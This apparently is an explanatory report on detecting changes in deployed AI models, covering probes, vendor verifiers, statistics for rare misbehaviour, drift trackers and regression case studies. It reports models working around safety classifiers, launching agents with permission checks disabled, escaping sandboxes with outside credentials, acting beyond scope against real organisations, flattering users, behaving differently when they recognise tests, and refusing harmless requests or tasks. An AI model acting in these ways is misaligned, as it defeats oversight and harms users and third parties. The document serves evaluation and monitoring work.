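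*API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing an endpoint with a single reference deployment confuses legitimate serving choices with model substitution. It therefore requires that a test flag each honest provider in its evaluation at most 10% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes, and finds this less sensitive to harmless changes in deployment. It still needs a trusted copy of the claimed model, so it can't check a closed model whose developer offers no trusted access.

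Some methods trade accuracy for an even simpler test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected single-token answers from 165 models for less than $35 in total. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both were 7.3%. The test is therefore useful for a first screening but too error-prone to justify a public accusation.

### Hidden outputs and recognisable probes

Providers can unintentionally make one-token probes harder to run. On 24 September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still allowed one. At the prices above, 16 tokens would raise the cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still cheap. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Chauvin and colleagues read the first token of that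 reasoning when they can. On Amazon Bedrock, two of OpenAI's open models did not return their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the probe, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour, and answer it with saved log probabilities or send it to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would do the provider more damage than an undisclosed update. That seems persuasive for a large developer with a reputation to protect, but less so for an anonymous reseller.

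Varying the probes makes them harder to recognise. In the laboratory, each model had at least 105 border inputs among 20,000 candidates, so an auditor can rotate them. Any one-token prompt still looks unusual, however. *KBF* (2026) uses harmless factual questions instead. For coding agents, *CertClaim* (2026) recommends drawing audit tasks from the same projects as the ordinary traffic.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. When a quarter of the traffic went to a substitute, *CertClaim* detected the substitution in 71% to 100% of audits with one batch of tasks and in 87% to 100% with four. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of substituted requests, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when the true share is half and each prompt gets 50 answers. Their estimate comes from simulations and assumes that the reseller treats audit requests like any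 other requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples in the audit.

### Checks run by model developers

Developers of open-weight models have reason to check how other companies host them, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that its K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and published a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used the test to debug vLLM, which is software for serving models.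 The fix was an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader successor to the earlier verifier. The company had traced many reports of odd benchmark scores to hosts and users who chose the wrong sampling settings, so the new verifier first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then tests image reading, tool calls, coding and mathematics. The mathematics test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens because long outputs expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss.

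These are the faults that a one-token probe is most likely to miss. The verifier measures quality directly instead of inferring it from a change. Moonshot has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells access to its own models, but it has published most of the tests for others to run. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is too slow and expensive to repeat every hour, but an auditor could run it when a one-token probe flags a possible change, and occasionally at other times.

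## Regressions in alignment and other rare behaviour

Moonshot's verifier can detect a damaged model because its mathematics problems have right answers, and the damage makes the model get many of them wrong. Alignment regressions are harder to measure. The behaviour may be very rare, or appear only in particular situations, so even a large test can miss it. Someone usually has to judge whether an answer counts as dishonest or reckless. Users may also like the change, in which case they will rate the worse model higher.

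Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no cases, while a service with ten million completions a day would have about 1,000 cases daily.

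### What zero cases can prove

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and never sees the behaviour. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 300 runs, the tester can say only that its rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without the behaviour.

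The bound holds only if the tester would notice every case. If a judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The runs must also cover the situations that matter. Suppose a model always misbehaves in 2% of situations and never in the rest. A test that runs ten randomly chosen situations 100 times each has an 82% chance of missing the problem, but one that runs 1,000 different situations once each will almost certainly find it.

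Anthropic initially missed one incident when it looked for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four, with no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a useful estimate of the risk, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access. The denominator should be the number of runs in which the model could have reached a real system.

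### Small counts

When a behaviour appears only a few times, exact tests are safer than the normal approximation. Suppose it appears once in 10,000 runs of the old version and six times in 10,000 runs of the new one. As with the flips in McNemar's test, the p-value is the chance of at least six heads in seven coin tosses, which is 8/128, or 0.063. If the behaviour had appeared seven times in the new version, the p-value would be 9/256, or 0.035. Fisher's exact test gives nearly the same answers and also works when the behaviour is common.

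The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The observed rate is 21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 10% to 36%. If a newer model did the same in three of 43 runs, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.12. The count would have to fall to two for the improvement to be significant at the 5% level.

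Larger tests soon become expensive. Detecting a doubling of a rare rate p takes about 24/p runs of each version, by the usual sample-size formula at 5% significance and 80% power. That is about 24,000 runs per version if the original rate is one in 1,000, and 240,000 if it is one in 10,000.

An imperfect judge further increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The share of flagged answers then rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%, and detecting that change takes nearly eight times as many runs as with a perfect judge. Having people check every flagged answer removes most of this noise.

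### Anthropic's sandbox figures

Testers can also make a rare behaviour more common by giving the model more opportunities for it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports such a test from November 2026. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine an agent. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

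The value of these comparisons depends on the number of scenarios. If Anthropic ran the same number for each model and counted each scenario once, it must have run at least 359 per model, because no smaller number can give both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 360 scenarios, the two models would have broken out in 11 and 12 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 360 is 1.5% to 5.4%.

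Telling 3.1% from 3.3% reliably would take about 120,000 independent scenarios per model. Running both models on the same scenarios would reduce this to about 63,000 if half of their failures coincided. Detecting the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models would take far fewer. With 30 scenarios each, Mythos 5 would typically fail 12 and Opus 5.5 would fail one, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.001.

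Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to escape. This is well supported in comparison with Mythos 5, but unless Anthropic ran an enormous test, there is no good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better or worse than Opus 5.5. The test could still be useful for monitoring, since about 720 scenarios per version would be enough to detect a later update that doubled the rate from 3.1% to 6.2%. But none of these rates carries over to ordinary use, where the sandbox is stronger and few tasks give the model a reason to leave it.

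### The flattering GPT-4o

Testing can also miss common behaviour. OpenAI described the best-known case in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

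The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

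Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch tests did not include a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

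By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that launching had been the wrong decision, and that it would block future launches over such qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good.

Sampling noise had little to do with this failure. The A/B tests measured whether people liked the answers, and a larger test would only have made the misleading result more statistically significant. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 30% on prompts in which users describe a bad plan, a direct test would have needed only about 60 such prompts per version to detect the rise. The testers' unease alone was weak evidence, since people often feel that an unfamiliar model is off, but it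 was still a good reason to ask what had changed and to test the answer before launch.

### Grok's altered system prompts

Some alignment failures are abrupt enough to detect without statistics. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July, it praised Hitler, and xAI said a faulty update had been active for 16 hours.

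The May incident was easy to recognise because the normal rate of such replies is close to zero. If an unchanged Grok brought up the subject unprompted once in 100,000 replies, the chance of finding three cases in 100 replies chosen beforehand would be about one in six billion. Screenshots that people pick out of millions of replies are weaker evidence, since a million replies would contain about ten cases even if the model had not changed. In May, many users got the same odd response within hours, and anyone could check by asking Grok something else. The February instruction was visible in the system prompt, so reading the prompt was enough to confirm it.

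### Looking for changes nobody specified

An evaluation for sycophancy helps only if somebody thinks of sycophancy first. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, offer a method that looks for differences without a list of suspects. It compares an original model with a modified one:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups by topic, and have both models answer every prompt.
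2. Divide the prompts in each group into two separate sets.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and have it propose one difference between the two models.
4. Give a second language model that proposed difference and single answers from the other set, without saying which model wrote them. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 according to which model the description fits better.
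5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of differences tested.

The split matters because anyone who reads 20 pairs of answers will find some pattern in them, just as a programmer will eventually see three failures in a row. A pattern that arose by chance won't help identify answers to new prompts.

Pope and colleagues first checked the method on a model they had secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or interest. They ran the method four times for each persona, using only prompts about other subjects. Every run produced at least one confirmed difference that described the persona, and on average 65% of the groups described it.

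They then examined three real modifications of small open models: training a model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts directly in a model's weights, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposed differences the method confirmed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Personality prompts (135 proposed) | Text openings (50 proposed) | Questions about misconceptions (15 proposed) |
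|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The most surprising results came from the edited model, which often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about its personality, had shown almost no change. The model meant to forget Harry Potter left more blanks and made more factual errors when completing texts about other people and things, though the effect was mild.

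No difference was confirmed in the 135 personality groups for the Harry Potter model, which suggests that the method doesn't simply report differences that aren't there. The method costs about nine cents per proposed difference, or around $18 per modification for all 200 in the table. A developer could use it before each update, and it might well have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, which affected ordinary conversations.

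The method is much less suited to rare behaviour. It compares typical answers, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers will almost never appear among the 20 pairs. The results also depend on the prompts, as the Harry Potter case shows. A confirmed difference is often a long description with several parts, and the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart. A developer who reads that the new version is "more willing to justify deception" still needs a targeted test of deception to measure how much more willing it is.

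### When the model recognises the test

The measured rate of a behaviour can change because the model has become better at recognising tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models in a simulated AI lab would sabotage safety research, and also analysed how well the models could tell a test from real use.

In Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, in a way that affected its behaviour, in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures, which come from a reading of the models' internal states, and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk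 Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If the share of scenarios it recognises as tests rises from 35% to 43%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 6.9% to 6.1%. This would look like a small improvement, even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed. The same effect could hide a real regression.

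An effect of that size could easily hide or reverse the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% in the sandbox test. It is a less likely explanation for the fall from 39%. If Mythos 5.2 still broke out in 39% of the scenarios it took to be real, and never in the others, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests to reach a measured rate of 3.1%. That is far above the 43% in the audits, though those were different tests, and the sandbox scenarios may have been easier to recognise.

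A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may attack a network more readily if it thinks the network is simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

Comparing transcripts in which the model recognised the test with those in which it didn't gives only a rough idea of how recognition affects behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios are easier to recognise and also differ in other ways. A better experiment runs each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compares them as pairs. If the rate of the behaviour barely differs between the versions, a change in recognition is unlikely to explain a change in the score.

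### Refusing too much and too little

Safety tests often count refusals, and a model can err by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Making it more cautious usually reduces the first error and increases the second. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite pattern. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

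A single score can hide changes in how often a model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Suppose a test contains 500 requests of each kind, and the old version refuses 90% of the harmful ones and answers 90% of the harmless ones. The new version refuses only 80% of the harmful requests but answers all the harmless ones. Both versions score 90%, although the new one answers 100 harmful requests instead of 50. If only 1% of the requests were harmful, as might happen in a sample of ordinary traffic, the score would rise from 90% to 99.8%. On the 500 harmful requests alone, the drop from 90% to 80% is more than four standard errors.

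A safeguard may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate, because it has become more lenient, or because it receives fewer risky requests. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the block count can't confirm this. To distinguish the three causes, a developer needs to send the same harmful and harmless requests before and after the change.

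These requests have to go through the deployed system because safeguards differ between products built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections for cybersecurity and biology. The system prompt also affects behaviour. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than without those instructions.

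Even separate error rates can hide a regression if they average over subjects. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer whose product handles location data would want a separate baseline for surveillance requests, with enough requests to detect a change in their error rate alone.

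## Public studies and trackers of model drift

Outside researchers first drew wide attention to changes in deployed language models in the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered all four versions through its API, so the researchers could send each the same questions.

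In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that an online judge accepted exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 answered 5 of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21, and when the researchers wrapped those questions in a popular jailbreak prompt, it answered 31, down from 78. Both models improved by about two points on 467 visual puzzles, but around 90% of the answers hadn't changed, so chance could easily account for the gain.

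Many users who already believed GPT-4 had deteriorated took the paper as confirmation. The drops in GPT-4's scores on the prime-number and programming tests were far too large to be sampling noise. The later dispute was about what those tests had measured.

### Prime numbers and default guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, because smaller factors might give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They considered all four versions equally bad at the task.

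Chen and colleagues revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the expanded set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so its accuracy was barely better than chance.

The added composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, so the March score of 84% doesn't necessarily contradict their finding. About 67% of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a score of 83.7%. The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely, judged the reasoning mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions correct. But in one answer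 that both teams quote, GPT-4 lists the possible factors of 19,997 and states that none of them divides it, without showing any division.

The results of a second task in the revised paper are harder to explain by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. The task had 500 questions, each about how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. The researchers ran both tasks with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to think step by step.

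| Version | Primes, answer only | Primes, step by step | Happy numbers, answer only | Happy numbers, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4 could not have scored 83.6% on the happy-number questions in March by giving the same default answer every time. It followed the prompt's instruction to work through the numbers. In June it did not follow that instruction, and its average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. Most of the time it answered that there was one happy number. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version skipped the steps when they ran the prime-number prompts.

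The programming result has a similar explanation. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, so the online judge could not run it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had never checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour on a particular prompt, and conclude that the paper shows only a change in behaviour. That seems right, since the June version might have worked through the steps with a different prompt. But a developer whose product relied on the old prompt would still have had a regression, because the product would have worked in March and then failed in June until the developer found a new prompt or stripped out the quotation marks.

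The study therefore supports the claim that the same service can behave very differently after three months. It doesn't show that GPT-4 became less able overall, and Zaharia confirmed that the authors weren't accusing OpenAI of degrading it on purpose. Large drops may also have been unusual. The revised paper cites ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found shifts mostly below 5% on common benchmarks.

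### The winter-break hypothesis

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and told users the change "certainly isn't intentional". Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

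Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, used the API to test whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He sent the same programming request many times, with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December. The 477 answers for each month had an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, presumably in characters. The difference is about 5%, and a t-test gave a p-value below 0.00000023. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Lynch's post on his blog.

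CIO Dive reports that some people who tried to repeat the test had trouble reproducing the result. How much those failures count against Lynch's result depends on how many answers each person collected. His figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 in answer length, so a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have 80% power to detect an effect of the size he reported. With 80 answers for each month, it would miss a real effect of that size nearly half the time.

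Chance is an unlikely explanation for Lynch's result. Even if he had checked the p-value repeatedly, or picked the most different pair out of all twelve months, it would still be very small after correcting for that. Serving conditions could have differed between the two sets of answers, since his post doesn't say whether he alternated between the two dates or ran one batch after the other. All 954 answers were to a single request, so they provide almost no evidence about other requests. Testing every month on a few dozen different tasks would have been much more informative than collecting more answers to the same one.

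Even a solid result would not have explained the complaints. Lynch compared two prompts, not the same system in November and December, and an answer that is 5% shorter isn't necessarily worse. Users angry about unfinished code had probably noticed a bigger change than that. Semafor called the hypothesis "not proven", which is still fair. According to CIO Dive, James Zou connected the laziness with the unintended changes he and his colleagues had found that summer.

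### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

A tracker repeats the same test every day, so it can show when a score fell and whether it recovered. The main obstacle is cost, which led one early tracker, DailyBench, to stop after 40 days.

The best-known tracker now comes from MarginLab, a company that says it is not affiliated with any model developer. MarginLab set it up after Anthropic publicly described several faults from 2025. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems. It treats each task as an independent pass or fail and reports any statistically significant difference in the daily, weekly or monthly pass rate. The dashboard also shows how many tokens and tool calls the agent used and how long it took. MarginLab runs a similar tracker for OpenAI's Codex.

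MarginLab always uses the newest release of Claude Code and Anthropic's best available model, according to its own description quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Only the tasks stay the same. This suits a tracker meant to measure what users get, but a drop in the score could come from the model, the harness or the servers.

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. A link to it on Hacker News drew hundreds of comments. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. He also said, in answer to a question, that the company had internal tests for degradation but that harnesses are hard to evaluate, and that it had added tests for this fault.

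Anthropic's reply confirmed only that something had gone wrong that week, though many readers took it as confirmation of the month-long drop. The dates of the fault don't match that drop well. A fault that lasts three days in a month would have to lower the pass rate by 40 points on those days to bring the monthly average down by 4.

### Was the January drop real?

MarginLab's thresholds for significance are 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for 1,400 runs over four weeks. The daily threshold matches the binomial formula for a pass rate of 55%, which gives a standard error of 7.0 points, multiplied by 1.96. For the longer periods the formula gives 5.2 and 2.6, slightly more than MarginLab's thresholds.

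These thresholds treat the baseline as exact. One commenter objected that the baseline is also an estimate, so the test should use the uncertainty of the difference. Another noticed that the graph began only on 8 January, which left about three weeks of data. If the first week served as the baseline for the other two, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points, and a 4-point drop would have a p-value of about 0.22.

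But that calculation assumes new tasks every day, and MarginLab appears to reuse the same 50. If those tasks switch between passing and failing as often as the ones in *WatchPoint*, the standard error is only 1.6 points and the p-value is about 0.01. The drop is therefore either unremarkable or fairly strong evidence of a real decline, depending on how often an unchanged Claude Code gets different results on the same task. MarginLab could settle this by counting how many tasks passed more often in the first week than later, and how many passed less often. A clear result would still apply only to these 50 tasks, not to programming in general.

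The tracker doesn't seem to correct for repeated testing either. If each daily test had a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. In practice, the daily test may not be sensitive enough. With the flip rate from *WatchPoint*, the 13.8-point threshold is four standard deviations away, so a stable system would almost never cross it. The monthly test is more prone to false alarms, because a baseline error of two or three points is enough to trigger one and would keep triggering it every day.

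### What a more sensitive tracker would cost

Ofir Press, one of the creators of the original SWE-bench, said that much of the movement in MarginLab's scores could be noise. He recommended running each of 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's developer has said that the existing 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, which is why the tracker uses a $200-a-month subscription. At the same price per run, Press's design would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

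The table compares the designs. The detectable drop is the drop that a two-sided 5% test would find 80% of the time. It is larger than MarginLab's thresholds because, when the true drop equals a threshold, the measured drop crosses it only about half the time. The fourth column uses the binomial formula, and the fifth assumes that an unchanged system flips on 11.5% of tasks, as in *WatchPoint*. For the trackers, both columns treat the baseline as exact and ignore daily changes in server conditions.

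| Design | Held fixed | Runs | Detectable drop, binomial (points) | Detectable drop, reused tasks (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, primes and composites | Questions, prompts, settings | 1,000 per version | 6.3 | 3.0 | One-off |
| MarginLab, one day | Tasks | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | $200 a month |
| MarginLab, one week | Tasks | 350 | 7.5 | 3.6 | Same |
| MarginLab, four weeks | Tasks | 1,400 | 3.7 | 1.8 | Same |
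| Press's proposal, one day | Tasks | 1,500 to 3,000 | 3.6 to 2.5 | 1.7 to 1.2 | $3,000 to $9,000 a day |

MarginLab could roughly halve the smallest drop it can detect, without paying for more runs, by basing its limits on how much the results for these tasks normally vary. Press's design would still be far better at catching a fault that lasts two or three days. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability probes cost cents a year and detect changes, but they can't measure a drop in coding ability.

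Several commenters were sure that Claude gets worse when Americans start work. Anthropic denies that it lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. A tracker that runs once a day can't test this, but it could if it ran the same 50 tasks at both a busy hour and a quiet one. That would double the number of runs and give 1,500 pairs over 30 days. If the two results differed in 11.5% of pairs, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between the two hours would be detectable.

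### The tracker during the faults of March and April

The tracker had a harder test in the spring, when three faults in Claude Code overlapped with two months of complaints. On 6 April, Hacker News user StanAngeloff described a noticeable decline and added that MarginLab's tracker was "reporting Nominal" (*Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*). Two of the faults had begun by then. Anthropic says it fixed the last of the three by 20 April.

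One of the faults was almost impossible to detect with this kind of test. Anthropic later explained that it made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A benchmark run works through its task without a break, so it would never trigger the fault.

The other fault, a lower default reasoning effort, should have affected the benchmark if MarginLab used the default setting. Either the pass rate on these tasks fell too little to cross the threshold, or the lower setting had become part of the baseline. Output token counts might have revealed this change sooner, since a model usually produces fewer tokens when it reasons less.

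Another commenter suspected that Anthropic could recognise the tracker and give it better service, or that the tracker paid API prices and so escaped cuts aimed at subscribers. The second is probably wrong, because MarginLab has said it uses a subscription. The first is possible in principle, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it, and the two faults can be explained without it. A "Nominal" reading meant that these 50 tasks showed no significant drop, and people working in long, interrupted sessions had good reason to trust their own logs more.

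### Rival trackers

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a tracker that also uses SWE-Bench-Pro. The baseline for each model version is the median pass rate from the first 14 days after its release. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. Codex scored 58%, 54% and 56% with three successive models.

Brown concludes from Claude Code's latest daily score, about 52%, that it had recently declined. If a day's score comes from about 50 tasks, as at MarginLab, an unchanged system with a true rate of 65% would score that low roughly one day in 30, so one such day would be expected in five weeks with one model. An average of 52% over a whole week would be very strong evidence of a decline, but Brown mentions a slide of about seven days without giving a weekly figure. The flat result for Codex is also uncertain, because baselines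 this noisy could hide a real difference of several points between versions.

Brown sells access to many models through one API and recommends switching when a model declines, so he has a commercial interest in finding drift. That is a reason to want the daily results behind his figures, though not to reject the figures.

Model developers could publish such figures themselves, as some commenters asked Anthropic to do. Moonshot partly does this with its verifier, which compares other hosts with Moonshot's own service but doesn't track that service over time.

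### Claims that spread in April 2026

Willison (2025) wrote in August 2025 that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, in a post about one that Anthropic had just confirmed. A Hacker News commenter who runs a consumer product built on a language model said they had several times announced an improvement that hadn't shipped, and users immediately wrote in to say that the missing performance was back. This is only an anecdote, but it is about people judging an AI system, unlike most research on placebo effects.

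The most widely shared number in April came from BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark called BridgeBench. On 12 April it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference seemed to come from one result that nobody had repeated.

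Calcraft's objection is decisive. Even if the extra tasks had been no harder than the original six, the difference between pass-or-fail scores on six tasks and on 30 would have a standard error of about 17 points. BridgeMind's result was therefore not evidence of a decline, although Claude Code did have real faults that week.

The complaint from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, was much better supported. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found Claude stopping early more often and editing files before it had researched the problem. With that many tool calls, sampling noise is not a serious worry. But nobody controlled the tasks, so a change in the team's work could also have caused the shift. Laurenzo also estimated how deeply Claude was reasoning, but Anthropic disputed the estimate.

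The decline in these logs starts in February, before the first of the three faults that Anthropic confirmed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed to a different change: on 9 February, Opus 4.6 began setting its own amount of reasoning for each task. That could explain the earlier part of the decline, but testing it would have required running the same tasks with the old and new settings.

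## Confirmed regressions and why tests missed them

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly confirmed several regressions in their models and coding agents. Their accounts include details that no outside tracker could have provided, such as how many requests a fault affected and why the company's own tests missed it.

### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

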